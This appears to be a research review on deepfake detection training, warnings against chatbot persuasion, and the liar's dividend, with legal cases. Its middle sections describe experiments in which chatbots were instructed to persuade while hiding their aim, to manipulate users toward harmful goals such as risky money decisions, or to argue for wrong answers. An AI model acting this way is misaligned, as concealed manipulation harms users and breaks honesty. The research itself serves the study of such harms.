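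Each participant judged real photographs and fakes from just one generator. Between two tests, some watched a five-minute video about flaws common to various generators and answered ten practice questions with explanations. Others watched a shorter video and answered five questions about the generator whose images they would see. The table shows overall accuracy when people judged one image at a time.

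| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

General training made people significantly worse at recognising real photographs in the groups shown images from StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. In the Stable Diffusion 3.5 group, the decline was large enough to lower overall accuracy. Training on a single generator did not make any group significantly worse at recognising real photographs.

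The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But practice cannot easily explain the difference between the two kinds of training, because the researchers randomly assigned people to them.

Guo, Jia and colleagues recommend specific training, but every fake their participants saw came from the generator they had just studied, which rarely happens outside an experiment. Someone looking at a suspicious profile picture does not know which program might have made it, and would have to remember several lists of flaws. That is close to the general training, which did worse. Specific training seems more useful to investigators tracking a campaign that keeps using the same tool.

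### How long the lessons last

The benefit of an inoculation usually fades within weeks. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* summarises research in which the effect of a 15-minute misinformation game had worn off after two months, but lasted three months when participants took repeated tests.

The lasting effect may have been suspicion, kept up by the repeated tests, rather than skill. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed two experiments from this line of research, the ones with 58 and 54 players in the table of games. Averaged over all the tests after the game, players' discrimination had not improved significantly in either experiment, but their bias had risen in both.

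*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that texts and videos could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games faded faster. People forgot what they had learned, and boosters that refreshed their memory helped. A single television programme or briefing includes no such booster, though the organiser of a briefing could send one to the people who attended.

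The two image studies with follow-ups had conflicting results. Two weeks after the digital literacy lessons, the groups that had received written or illustrated tips recognised about 68 per cent of fakes, compared with 63.5 per cent in the control group. Only 764 people took part in the follow-up, and the difference could be due to chance.

Guo, Jia and colleagues found no significant decline in performance after five months among the 342 participants who returned. Part of the follow-up reused images from the earlier test, which some people may have remembered, although performance on new images was similar. The study also had no untrained group, so it is impossible to tell how well people would have done five months later without the lesson. Still, participants practised and heard why each answer was right, which may have helped them remember the lesson better than reading a page of tips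 would have.

### When the flaws disappear

Remembering a lesson doesn't help if generators no longer make the mistakes it describes. The tips in the digital literacy study began with missing, extra or merged fingers, and used examples from DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator released in 2023. Guo, Jia and colleagues looked for 18 kinds of flaw in 100 faces from each generator. They found 16 kinds in the faces from GRAM-HD, including mismatched earrings and malformed teeth, but only five in those from GPT-5.

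Participants nevertheless recognised the GPT-5 faces more easily than those from StyleGAN2, a much older system. More than half of the GPT-5 faces looked too perfect, which people could notice without training. This is encouraging, but forgers could probably change that look easily. The researchers used the images as generated, whereas a forger can ask for an ordinary-looking snapshot, retouch the result or wait for a better model.

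An outdated lesson can do harm. Real photographs will still contain awkward hands, odd shadows and blurred edges after fakes no longer do, so people who look for these flaws will keep rejecting some real pictures. They may also accept a fake as real because it has none of the flaws they learned to look for.

Checking the source should remain useful for longer, because it does not depend on how good the fake is. A viewer can ask who published a recording first, whether that publisher has a reputation to lose, and whether anyone else has reported the event. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-made picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues recount that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services. Staff did not have to judge whether the picture was real from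 the image alone, and the delay was minor compared with the risk of sending a train over a broken bridge.

Checking can go wrong, however. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which searching online for a false story made people more likely to believe it, perhaps because they found other pages that repeated it. They also describe an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which included checking sources. The tips improved Americans' discernment by 26.5 per cent, but the effect did not last. Checking also takes time for every item, so few people will check most of what they see.

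Provenance records could make some of this work easier. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that shows what device or program produced it and how it has been edited. It can give people good reason to trust a real photograph, which a list of flaws cannot do. But most real pictures have no such record, and people would become less well calibrated if they treated its absence as a sign of fakery. Records also get lost when people take screenshots of images, crop them and repost them on other platforms. Guo, Jia and colleagues point out the same problem with labels.

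Knowledge of the person or event may also help people accept real recordings. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked 195 young adults to each judge four videos of public figures and say what they had relied on. Whether people relied on sight, sound, knowledge or some combination made no significant difference to their accuracy on deepfakes. On real videos, those who combined several kinds of evidence were more accurate, especially when one of them was knowledge. Chen and Goh did not train anyone, and some of the groups they compared were tiny, so this evidence is tentative. None of the deepfake training experiments taught people to check sources, search for other reports or read provenance records, so nobody knows whether such lessons would protect trust in real recordings better than lessons about flaws.

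## Showing people how chatbots persuade

A chatbot can try to change someone's mind without saying anything false. It can select accurate facts that favour one side and leave out the rest, so a person can check every sentence, find it true, and still be misled. Unlike a deepfake, such a response contains no fabrication to detect.

Knowing that the speaker wants something may protect people here. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how consumers learn what marketers are after, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. For example, a shopper who remembers that the salesperson earns a commission will hear a compliment as a sales tactic and give it less weight, without deciding whether the salesperson is lying.

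Calibrated trust in a chatbot depends on the chatbot's purpose as well as its accuracy. It is harder to measure than trust in recordings because researchers can't ask people to sort real items from fake ones. Instead, they usually measure how much a conversation changes people's opinions and whether a warning reduces that change.

### How far chatbots move opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. These methods mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring arguments to the individual. Where these methods made chatbots more persuasive, they also made the chatbots' claims less accurate. In a comment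 published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert points out that this does not mean falsehoods persuade better than facts.

Rand, Pennycook and colleagues had chatbots promote election candidates in experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. In the American experiment, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. A summary from Nature Asia (2025) says the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this evidently did not prevent the chatbots from persuading them, though they might have moved further if they had not known.

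### Telling people about the motive

Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice weakens persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

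Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people given no notice, by 13.1 among those who saw the AI label, and by only 6.3 among those who saw the instructions. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to a chatbot. This suggests that showing an audience the instructions behind a conversation is more useful than showing how fluently AI can talk.

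A much vaguer notice may work about as well. Orchinik and Rand tested one in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). They told some participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to move their opinion, usually away from the side they started on.

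The first experiment, with 1,992 Americans, was about housing policy. The second, with 1,216, covered 15 political questions and included a group that also learned which position the chatbot would argue for. In that experiment, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points and the more specific one by 3.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .86). Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5).

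The size of the cut is less certain than that interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points and the average change without a warning was 8.42, which implies a cut of about a quarter. This estimate is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The true cut could also be larger than either figure. The chatbot usually argued against people's starting position, so some of the 8.42 points may be extreme answers drifting back towards the middle, which a warning would not prevent.

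The warning barely affected trust in generative AI as a whole. People who were warned trusted it 0.83 points less on a 100-point scale than people who weren't (interval −2.35 to 0.69). A small loss of trust is possible, but the experiments were large enough to make a big one unlikely.

### Labelling manipulation as it happens

Political persuasion is often legitimate, unlike the kind Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) studied in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, where a chatbot gave personal advice while secretly pursuing a harmful aim. For example, it might steer someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Each of the 488 American participants chose a topic and sent the chatbot between seven and ten messages.

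For 238 participants, a notice appeared after the chatbot's third reply, saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a label under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. Participants could click to see the manipulative wording, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants used the same chatbot without labels.

Before talking to the chatbot, participants rated how true they found a statement it would later promote, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes". Their belief in the statement rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without labels and by 3.3 points with labels, which is 78 per cent less.

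Trust in the chatbot also fell sharply. On a seven-point scale, people without labels rated it 5.02 for good intentions and 4.59 for ethics, while those with labels rated it 3.51 and 2.81. The lower trust was better calibrated because the chatbot was manipulative, but participants were partly repeating what the labels had told them.

However, the labels were unrealistically good. Smith and colleagues took them from the plan the chatbot produced before each reply, which listed the tactic to use. When they had another AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly agreed with those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. The 78 per cent figure therefore shows what accurate labels can do, but nobody can yet supply such labels for an ordinary chatbot.

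Labels may work partly because they arrive at the right moment. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that mixed useful help with manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Without any warning, people followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 per cent. A briefing beforehand did not significantly reduce it, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

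A demonstration is more like the briefing, since people will usually encounter a manipulative chatbot days or months later. Orchinik and Rand's warning also came beforehand, but the conversation followed almost immediately and covered a single topic. The warning's effect is probably closer to the most a demonstration could achieve than to a typical result.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also asked people to flag manipulative replies, and 80 per cent never flagged one. The timely warnings made people more resistant to manipulation but not noticeably better at flagging it. A demonstrator who tests only whether an audience can recognise manipulation could therefore miss a real benefit, or claim one that does not affect behaviour.

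### After the reveal

At the end of Smith and colleagues' study, all participants learned that the chatbot had used manipulative tactics by design, and what its hidden aim had been. For the participants without labels, this was much like a staged demonstration, because they learned this after the chatbot had spent several minutes trying to manipulate them and they had mostly thought well of it.

The reveal only partly changed their opinion of the advice. Their average rating of its accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93 out of 7, and their intention to act on some of it fell from 4.24 to 3.63. But people who saw labels during the conversation had given lower ratings even before the reveal, 3.76 for accuracy and 3.23 for intention to act. Learning about the manipulation during the conversation evidently affected people more than learning about it afterwards.

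People can have innocent reasons to keep some of the advice, since a manipulative chatbot can still make a sensible suggestion. Smith and colleagues did not ask about the belief again after the reveal, so it is unclear whether the reveal undid the 15-point rise. This is a serious gap for anyone planning a similar demonstration, who needs to know that the audience leaves without the belief the chatbot planted.

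Participants rated AI assistants in general at the start of the study and again after the reveal. The table shows their average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement about AI assistants | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have their users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
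| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking it | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Seven of the eight falls were statistically significant. The exception was the fall, among people without labels, in the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind. This was also the only statement on which the two groups' falls differed significantly. Perhaps people without labels blamed the researchers who had written the instructions, whereas the labels kept connecting the chatbot's words with a hidden aim.

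In both groups, belief in the honesty of AI assistants fell most, by more than half a point. This is fairly sensible, because the study had just shown people that a helpful-sounding assistant can hide its purpose. It had given them much less reason to doubt AI assistants' competence, and their ratings of usefulness fell less.

### Why general trust fell in one study and not the other

The two results appear to conflict. A warning barely changed trust in AI, while experiencing manipulation and then learning about it lowered trust in AI in general.

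The results conflict mostly because the studies make different comparisons. Orchinik and Rand's 0.83 points is the difference in trust between warned and unwarned people, all of whom had talked to a persuasive chatbot. That difference would still be close to zero if trust had fallen by five points in both groups. Smith and colleagues measured how much trust fell over time within each group.

Smith and colleagues' data also allow a comparison between groups. Averaged over the four statements and converted to a 100-point scale, trust fell by about 4.5 points without labels and 7.4 points with them. The labels therefore reduced general trust by about three points, compared with 0.83 for the warning. The gap between the studies is much smaller in this comparison, and their questions differed anyway.

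General trust fell by 4.5 points even without labels. The conversation, the reveal or both could have caused this drop, as could answering the same questions again after half an hour of thinking about AI. Smith and colleagues had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, which would have helped to separate these causes. Weikmann and colleagues' deepfake experiment had such a comparison, and only the people who had been fooled lost trust. The same may well be true of chatbots, but nobody has shown it.

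Vividness may not be the explanation, even though being manipulated makes more of an impression than reading a paragraph. The labels made the manipulation far more vivid by exposing it in one reply after another, yet they did not significantly deepen the fall on three of the four statements.

The harm involved may matter more. A chatbot that secretly encourages people to gamble with their savings gives them much more reason to fear AI than one that argues for denser housing. After learning that a chatbot was secretly promoting an ordinary policy, participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study felt only five points colder towards it on a 100-point scale. In Smith and colleagues' study, the rating for good intentions fell by the equivalent of about 25 points. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

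Timing could also contribute. The participants whom Orchinik and Rand warned knew what was coming, so they had little reason to feel tricked. Smith and colleagues told people that a chatbot had manipulated them, then asked about AI in general within minutes, when any resentment was probably strongest. Neither team questioned people again later, so the loss of trust may have been as brief as the doubt that Hoes and colleagues observed, which disappeared within a week.

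### When less trust is an improvement

Whether a fall in trust does harm depends on how much trust people had to begin with. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people rely on chatbots too much. In one of its experiments, 420 students answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then received an AI assistant's advice on five of them. About half discussed the questions with the assistant, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. For each student, the assistant argued for the right answer on either all of the first four questions or none of them. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for a wrong answer to it.

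Some students learned the correct answer after each round. Among those who had discussed the questions, an assistant that had been wrong every time then persuaded only 21 per cent to give up their correct answer, compared with 67 per cent for one that had been right every time. Students who received no feedback did not adjust to the assistant's record. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48 per cent of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

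Across the experiments, students tended to trust the assistant from the first conversation, and lost trust only when feedback exposed its errors. Students in the first experiment had been told that it "may not always be correct", so such a routine caution does not seem to be enough. Students who had seen an assistant fail repeatedly also could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. It was following instructions, and a demonstration can reveal this.

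This makes some of the loss of trust in Smith and colleagues' study look healthy, especially the lower willingness to act on advice without checking it. Outside a laboratory, people rarely find out promptly whether a chatbot's advice was right, so they are likely to start with too much trust and keep it. But feedback taught the students about the assistant they were using, and those with a reliable one continued to trust it. A demonstration gives feedback about one deliberately corrupted chatbot, and the audience has to guess how far the lesson applies to the one on their phones.

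### Would warned people also resist good advice?

Chatbots can also persuade people of true and useful things. Orchinik and Rand cite research in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might use chatbots to inform the public. If a warning halves the effect of these conversations too, it may do more harm than good.

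Suppose an accurate chatbot moves people 8 points towards the truth, a misleading one moves them 8 points away, and one conversation in ten is with a misleading chatbot. On average, people move 6.4 points towards the truth. A warning that halved both effects would reduce this to 3.2 points, while one that halved only the misleading effect would raise it to 6.8. The first kind of warning would help only if more than half of all conversations were misleading.

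There are some reasons to fear that real warnings are of the first kind. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study relied on facts and evidence, but disclosing its instructions halved its influence. Orchinik and Rand note that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it, and one of the studies they cite for this was about debunking conspiracy theories. People also have limited ability to tell good arguments from bad. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's past record gave no clue to whether it was right. Of the people who disagreed with it, the assistant won over 81 per cent when it argued for the right answer and 71 per cent when it argued for the wrong one.

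Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw a chatbot's instructions thought less of the campaign behind it and favoured stronger penalties for that campaign. A health agency that openly used a persuasive chatbot might lose goodwill in the same way, even if everything the chatbot said was true. This could happen even though an honest chatbot has no hidden aim to disclose, which ought to make disclosing its instructions safer than a general warning.

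None of these studies of warnings and labels included a chatbot meant only to help, so they have the same weakness as a deepfake test without any real videos. Orchinik and Rand leave "prosocial persuasion" to future work. A suitable trial would randomly assign people to a demonstration or none, then to an accurate chatbot or a misleading one, and test whether they ended up closer to the truth. It should also measure trust in AI before the demonstration, after the reveal and some weeks later.

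## How liars gain when people know that fakes exist

Anyone who appears in an embarrassing recording benefits when people doubt real recordings. Two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, described this benefit, the liar's dividend, in their 2019 California Law Review article *Deep Fakes*. They expected it to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, so a campaign that warns people about fakes could help liars.

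Once the public knows that software can fake recordings, someone caught in a real, damaging recording can claim it is fake. Some people who would have believed the recording then withhold judgement, while supporters take the denial as a reason to stay loyal. Either reaction helps the liar, even if nobody is convinced that the recording is fake.

Politicians dismissed damaging evidence as fake before AI made this excuse plausible. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) recall in *The Liar's Dividend* that in 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". In the same year Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of him insulting women and black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic.

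### What a denial does to belief

A hypothetical example shows why the number of fakes that people think exist matters so much. Suppose viewers think that 5 per cent of damaging clips are fake. Everyone shown in a fake clip calls it fake, and so do 20 per cent of the people shown in genuine clips. Out of 1,000 clips, 50 are fake and all 50 are called fake, while 950 are genuine and 190 of those are called fake. A viewer who hears someone call a clip fake should therefore think there is a 190 in 240 chance, or about 79 per cent, that it is genuine.

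Now suppose that demonstrations persuade viewers that 30 per cent of damaging clips are fake. They would expect 140 denials from guilty people and 300 from innocent ones, so a denial leaves their belief in the clip at only 32 per cent. In general, if p is the supposed share of fakes and g is the share of guilty people who deny, then:

belief after a denial = (1 − p)g / [(1 − p)g + p]

| Supposed share of fakes | Belief before any denial | After a denial, if 20% of the guilty deny | If 50% of the guilty deny | If all the guilty deny |
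|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 79% | 90% | 95% |
| 30% | 70% | 32% | 54% | 70% |

In this example, the demonstrations help a guilty person in two ways. They lower belief by 25 points before any denial, and they increase the further drop caused by a denial from 16 points to 38.

A denial is most effective when few guilty people use it, so it should become less effective as it becomes routine. If every guilty person denies, viewers learn nothing from a denial about whether the clip is genuine, and their belief depends only on how common they think fakes are. Viewers who think fakes are common would still be more doubtful than before.

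Viewers who have seen the demonstrations put the chance that a denied clip is genuine at 32 per cent. Whether that is too low depends on how many damaging clips are fake. If 30 per cent are, the estimate is right, and most people who deny a clip are telling the truth. If the figure is still 5 per cent, the correct estimate is 79 per cent.

Awareness of fakes also protects innocent people. Viewers who think only 5 per cent of clips are fake will still be 79 per cent sure that a deepfake is real after the person it depicts truthfully denies it. A demonstration that realistically shows how common fakes are could help people who truthfully deny a clip without making liars more believable than they should be, but few demonstrations include a figure.

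### Experiments on politicians' denials

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether false denials work in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most participants read about it, but in two experiments some watched the original clip. The researchers then showed many of them an invented response from the politician, and explained the deception at the end.

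One kind of response said that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation. Another blamed the politician's opponents and appealed to loyal supporters. In four of the experiments, a comparison group saw no response. Participants then said whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them or donate to them, and the researchers combined the four answers into one score.

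The table shows the change in this score, in standard deviations, in the two experiments that used both text and video.

| False denial | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Blames opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear change | +0.14 |

Denying a text report clearly helped the politician. In the February 2021 experiment, about 44 per cent of people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw either denial. Across all four experiments that compared a denial of a text report with silence, the average gain in support was 0.17 standard deviations for appealing to uncertainty and 0.21 for blaming opponents.

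Blaming opponents raised the score by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. But support in the other party started so low that its members typically moved only from strongly refusing to support the politician to refusing, which would probably win few votes.

Denials were much less effective against video, producing a clear gain in only one of four tests. Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons why blaming opponents worked against video in November 2022 but not in February 2021. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent by then. The later experiment also took place just after national elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and it recruited participants through a different company.

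Growing awareness of deepfakes seems the least convincing of these explanations. If awareness were the reason, the appeal to uncertainty should have gained the most, because it relies on people knowing that anything could be fake. But that appeal gained nothing against video in either year.

The wording may also explain part of the difference between text and video. Politicians in the text version said the story was false, while those in the video version said the clip was a deepfake. The deepfake claim is bolder because it implies that someone made the effort to fabricate the clip.

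The reassuring finding that video evidence holds up against false denials is also the most dated. Schiff and colleagues collected all their data between February 2021 and November 2022, before convincing video generators were widely available. Williamson gives the same caveat in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a summary of the research for policymakers. Replications from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so nobody can be confident that the finding still holds.

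### Is it belief that changes, and do fakes matter?

The worked example assumes that a denial helps a politician by making people doubt the evidence. The experiments only partly support this. In three of them, the denials raised support for the politician without clearly reducing belief in the story. In the last one, the researchers asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words. Belief fell from 44 per cent with no response to about 35 per cent after either denial.

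Some people may reward a denial for reasons unrelated to deepfakes, for example because they like to see a politician stand up to the media. More accurate beliefs about deepfakes would not reduce that part of the liar's dividend.

An experiment in October 2021 raises doubt about whether citing misinformation helps a politician more than a plain denial does. Schiff and colleagues had 2,996 people read a politician's apology, a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, or the appeal to uncertainty. The appeal to uncertainty earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The plain denial earned 0.05 more than the apology, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two denials could also be due to chance (p = .17).

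A politician might therefore gain about as much by saying "I never said that" as by mentioning fakes. Schiff and colleagues accept that the dividend may be no larger than what liars have always gained from denial. They add that plain denials may work better now because the audience already knows about fakes. Their experiment could not test this because every participant already knew about misinformation.

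The denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, but trust was already low. Depending on the experiment, only 23 to 33 per cent of people who saw no denial said they trusted the media. In the October 2021 experiment, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the appeal to uncertainty than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. Each participant saw only one or two scandals, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of hearing such denials every week.

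### Denials in wartime

A case from Sudan shows that a false denial can fail in practice. In July 2023, a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, responded to a leaked recording of a political conversation by posting a statement on X that AI had produced it. Investigators found that the recording was genuine. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under the statement. Of these, 91.4 per cent expressed distrust of the statement and 1.9 per cent expressed trust.

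Many commenters argued on technical grounds that the recording was too complicated for AI, because speakers talked over one another, made inside jokes and used local slang. That was a sensible argument in 2023, but it gets weaker as the tools improve. People who reason this way would correctly conclude from a demonstration of a current voice generator that they can no longer rely on this argument.

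Other commenters cited Ardol's reputation or demanded that he take responsibility for his words. The most-liked comments are not a representative sample of the public, and people who already disliked Ardol may have been more likely to reply. The same excuse might have worked better for a more popular politician.

Another false claim of fakery was much more successful in Sudan. Early in the civil war that began in April 2023, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that any evidence he was alive was AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation. Of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing the rumour, 47.4 per cent distrusted the video or were unsure about it.

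Hemedti gained nothing from this claim, because his enemies made it. Mohamed attributes its success mainly to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept whatever suits one's loyalties, since many Sudanese wanted Hemedti dead. If that is right, knowing about deepfakes gave people an excuse to reject evidence they disliked, and knowing more about the technology might not have changed their minds.

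In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) found similar accusations in the early months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They collected 4,869 tweets from 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Ukraine, Zelensky or Putin, and analysed 1,231 after removing spam, bare headlines and other unsuitable material.

Much of the misinformation in these tweets came from people who called real footage fake. Sixty tweets did this, while only 11 correctly identified a deepfake. A common target was a genuine video of Vladimir Putin in which a glitch made his hand appear to pass through a microphone. Some users took this as evidence that he was ill or in hiding. Another 21 tweets called the whole war a deepfake.

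These figures cannot show which mistake was more common among the public, because every tweet in the sample contained the word "deepfake", which left out anyone who had simply believed one. Only two tweets dismissed real combat footage, although Twomey and colleagues restricted their use of such footage and make no claim about how often this happened. Most of the accusations also came from onlookers rather than from someone trying to escape blame, so they are evidence of a climate in which a liar might do well, but they don't show that any liar did.

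In the same war, awareness of fakes helped an honest person. Before the invasion, the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might release a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. In March 2022 hackers put one on a Ukrainian news website, and Twomey and colleagues report that Zelensky quickly exposed it. Thirty-six tweets in their sample described the fake as expected. The video was poorly made, so the warning may have been only part of what helped him.

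### Deepfake claims in court

Courts are a useful place to see whether a bare denial succeeds, because judges have to rule on a claim of fakery and explain their decision. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes how the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for sexual abuse. The evidence included a video of the assault, which took place while the victim was asleep. Police never found the device used to record the video.

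The defence pointed to general publicity about deepfakes, which is what a demonstration produces, but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video. The victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court decided that her testimony was enough to let the jury see the video.

Other courts have responded similarly. In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that Canadian judges now have guidance on this "deepfake defence". Under this guidance, they should neither accept such a claim just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it.

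Few American federal judges have faced the problem so far. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules of their courts, asked in December 2025 for a survey. Of the 931 judges who responded the following month, only 15 had encountered a claim that a recording or photograph was a deepfake, and ten of those had encountered just one. The survey would have missed cases where jurors privately doubted a genuine recording without anyone formally challenging it.

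The committee has drafted a rule, 901(c), for disputes over alleged deepfakes. The person who calls an item a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The side presenting the item would then have to show that it was more likely genuine than not. A denial without evidence would therefore fail, but a well-supported challenge would be harder to overcome than under the present rules.

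A court that demands evidence from the challenger can also harm an innocent person who cannot afford an expert. The committee's papers mention an informant who gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, which led it to indict an innocent person. The truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant. A person indicted on such evidence would be right to call it fake, but might have little to support the claim except their own word.

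Ordinary witnesses may not be able to settle whether a recording is real either. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in Virginia, a defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The court accepted the recording after hearing from someone who knew the defendant's voice. According to a note in the committee's papers, a good deepfake can fool people who know the voice, so the defendant's claim failed without anyone showing that it was false.

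In October 2026 judges were still considering whether to change the rules. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned that real evidence is hard to tell from fake, although courts had reported few cases. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" their wider project on AI evidence.

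A politician can get away with calling a real recording a deepfake much more easily than a trial lawyer can, because voters cannot make the politician produce evidence or answer questions under oath. A lawyer who makes the same claim without grounds takes a real risk. In a New York case cited in the committee's papers, a court overturned a judgment for the defendant after the defence lawyer had argued, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

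### Do demonstrations help liars?

A demonstration produces a liar's dividend only if it makes people doubt real recordings and that doubt makes them more willing to accept a false denial. There is some evidence for each step. Ternovski and colleagues found that warnings about deepfakes raised doubt about real videos, and Schiff and colleagues found that false denials raise support for politicians, at least when the evidence against them is written. But no published study seems to have followed people from seeing a demonstration to reacting to a false denial.

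Clark and Lewandowsky came fairly close to testing Chesney and Citron's claim. They found that a general warning about fakes weakened belief in a fictional official's guilt, even when the video was real. But the official never denied anything, so the experiment shows only the loss of belief that comes before a denial. A fuller experiment would show a demonstration to half the participants, wait a few days, and then give everyone a real recording with or without a denial. If Chesney and Citron are right, the denial should lower belief more among those who saw the demonstration than among those who didn't, as it does in the worked example.

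In an American criminal trial, *United States v. Peterson*, the defence wanted to show the jury how easily anyone can fake a text message. An appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to forbid the demonstration in 2019, because the defence had not tried to connect it with the messages in the case. The judges evidently thought that it could make jurors doubt genuine messages, though nobody tested whether it would have.

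Twomey and colleagues found a few people who reacted as the judges feared. In 2022 the Ukrainian government released a computer-generated video of bombs falling on Paris and a deepfake of Putin admitting to Russian war crimes. Neither was meant to deceive anyone, but 15 tweets in the sample expressed distrust of Ukraine's other material because the government had shown how well it could fake things. In one of them, the writer began to doubt the evidence that Russia was involved in shooting down the airliner MH17 over Ukraine in 2014.

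Twomey and colleagues advise governments and other bodies that depend on public trust never to use deepfakes in their messages. Fifteen tweets are thin evidence for such a broad rule, and some of these users may have distrusted Ukraine already. Still, the advice is easy for a police force or election office to follow, and either may one day need people to believe its own footage.

### Answering a false denial

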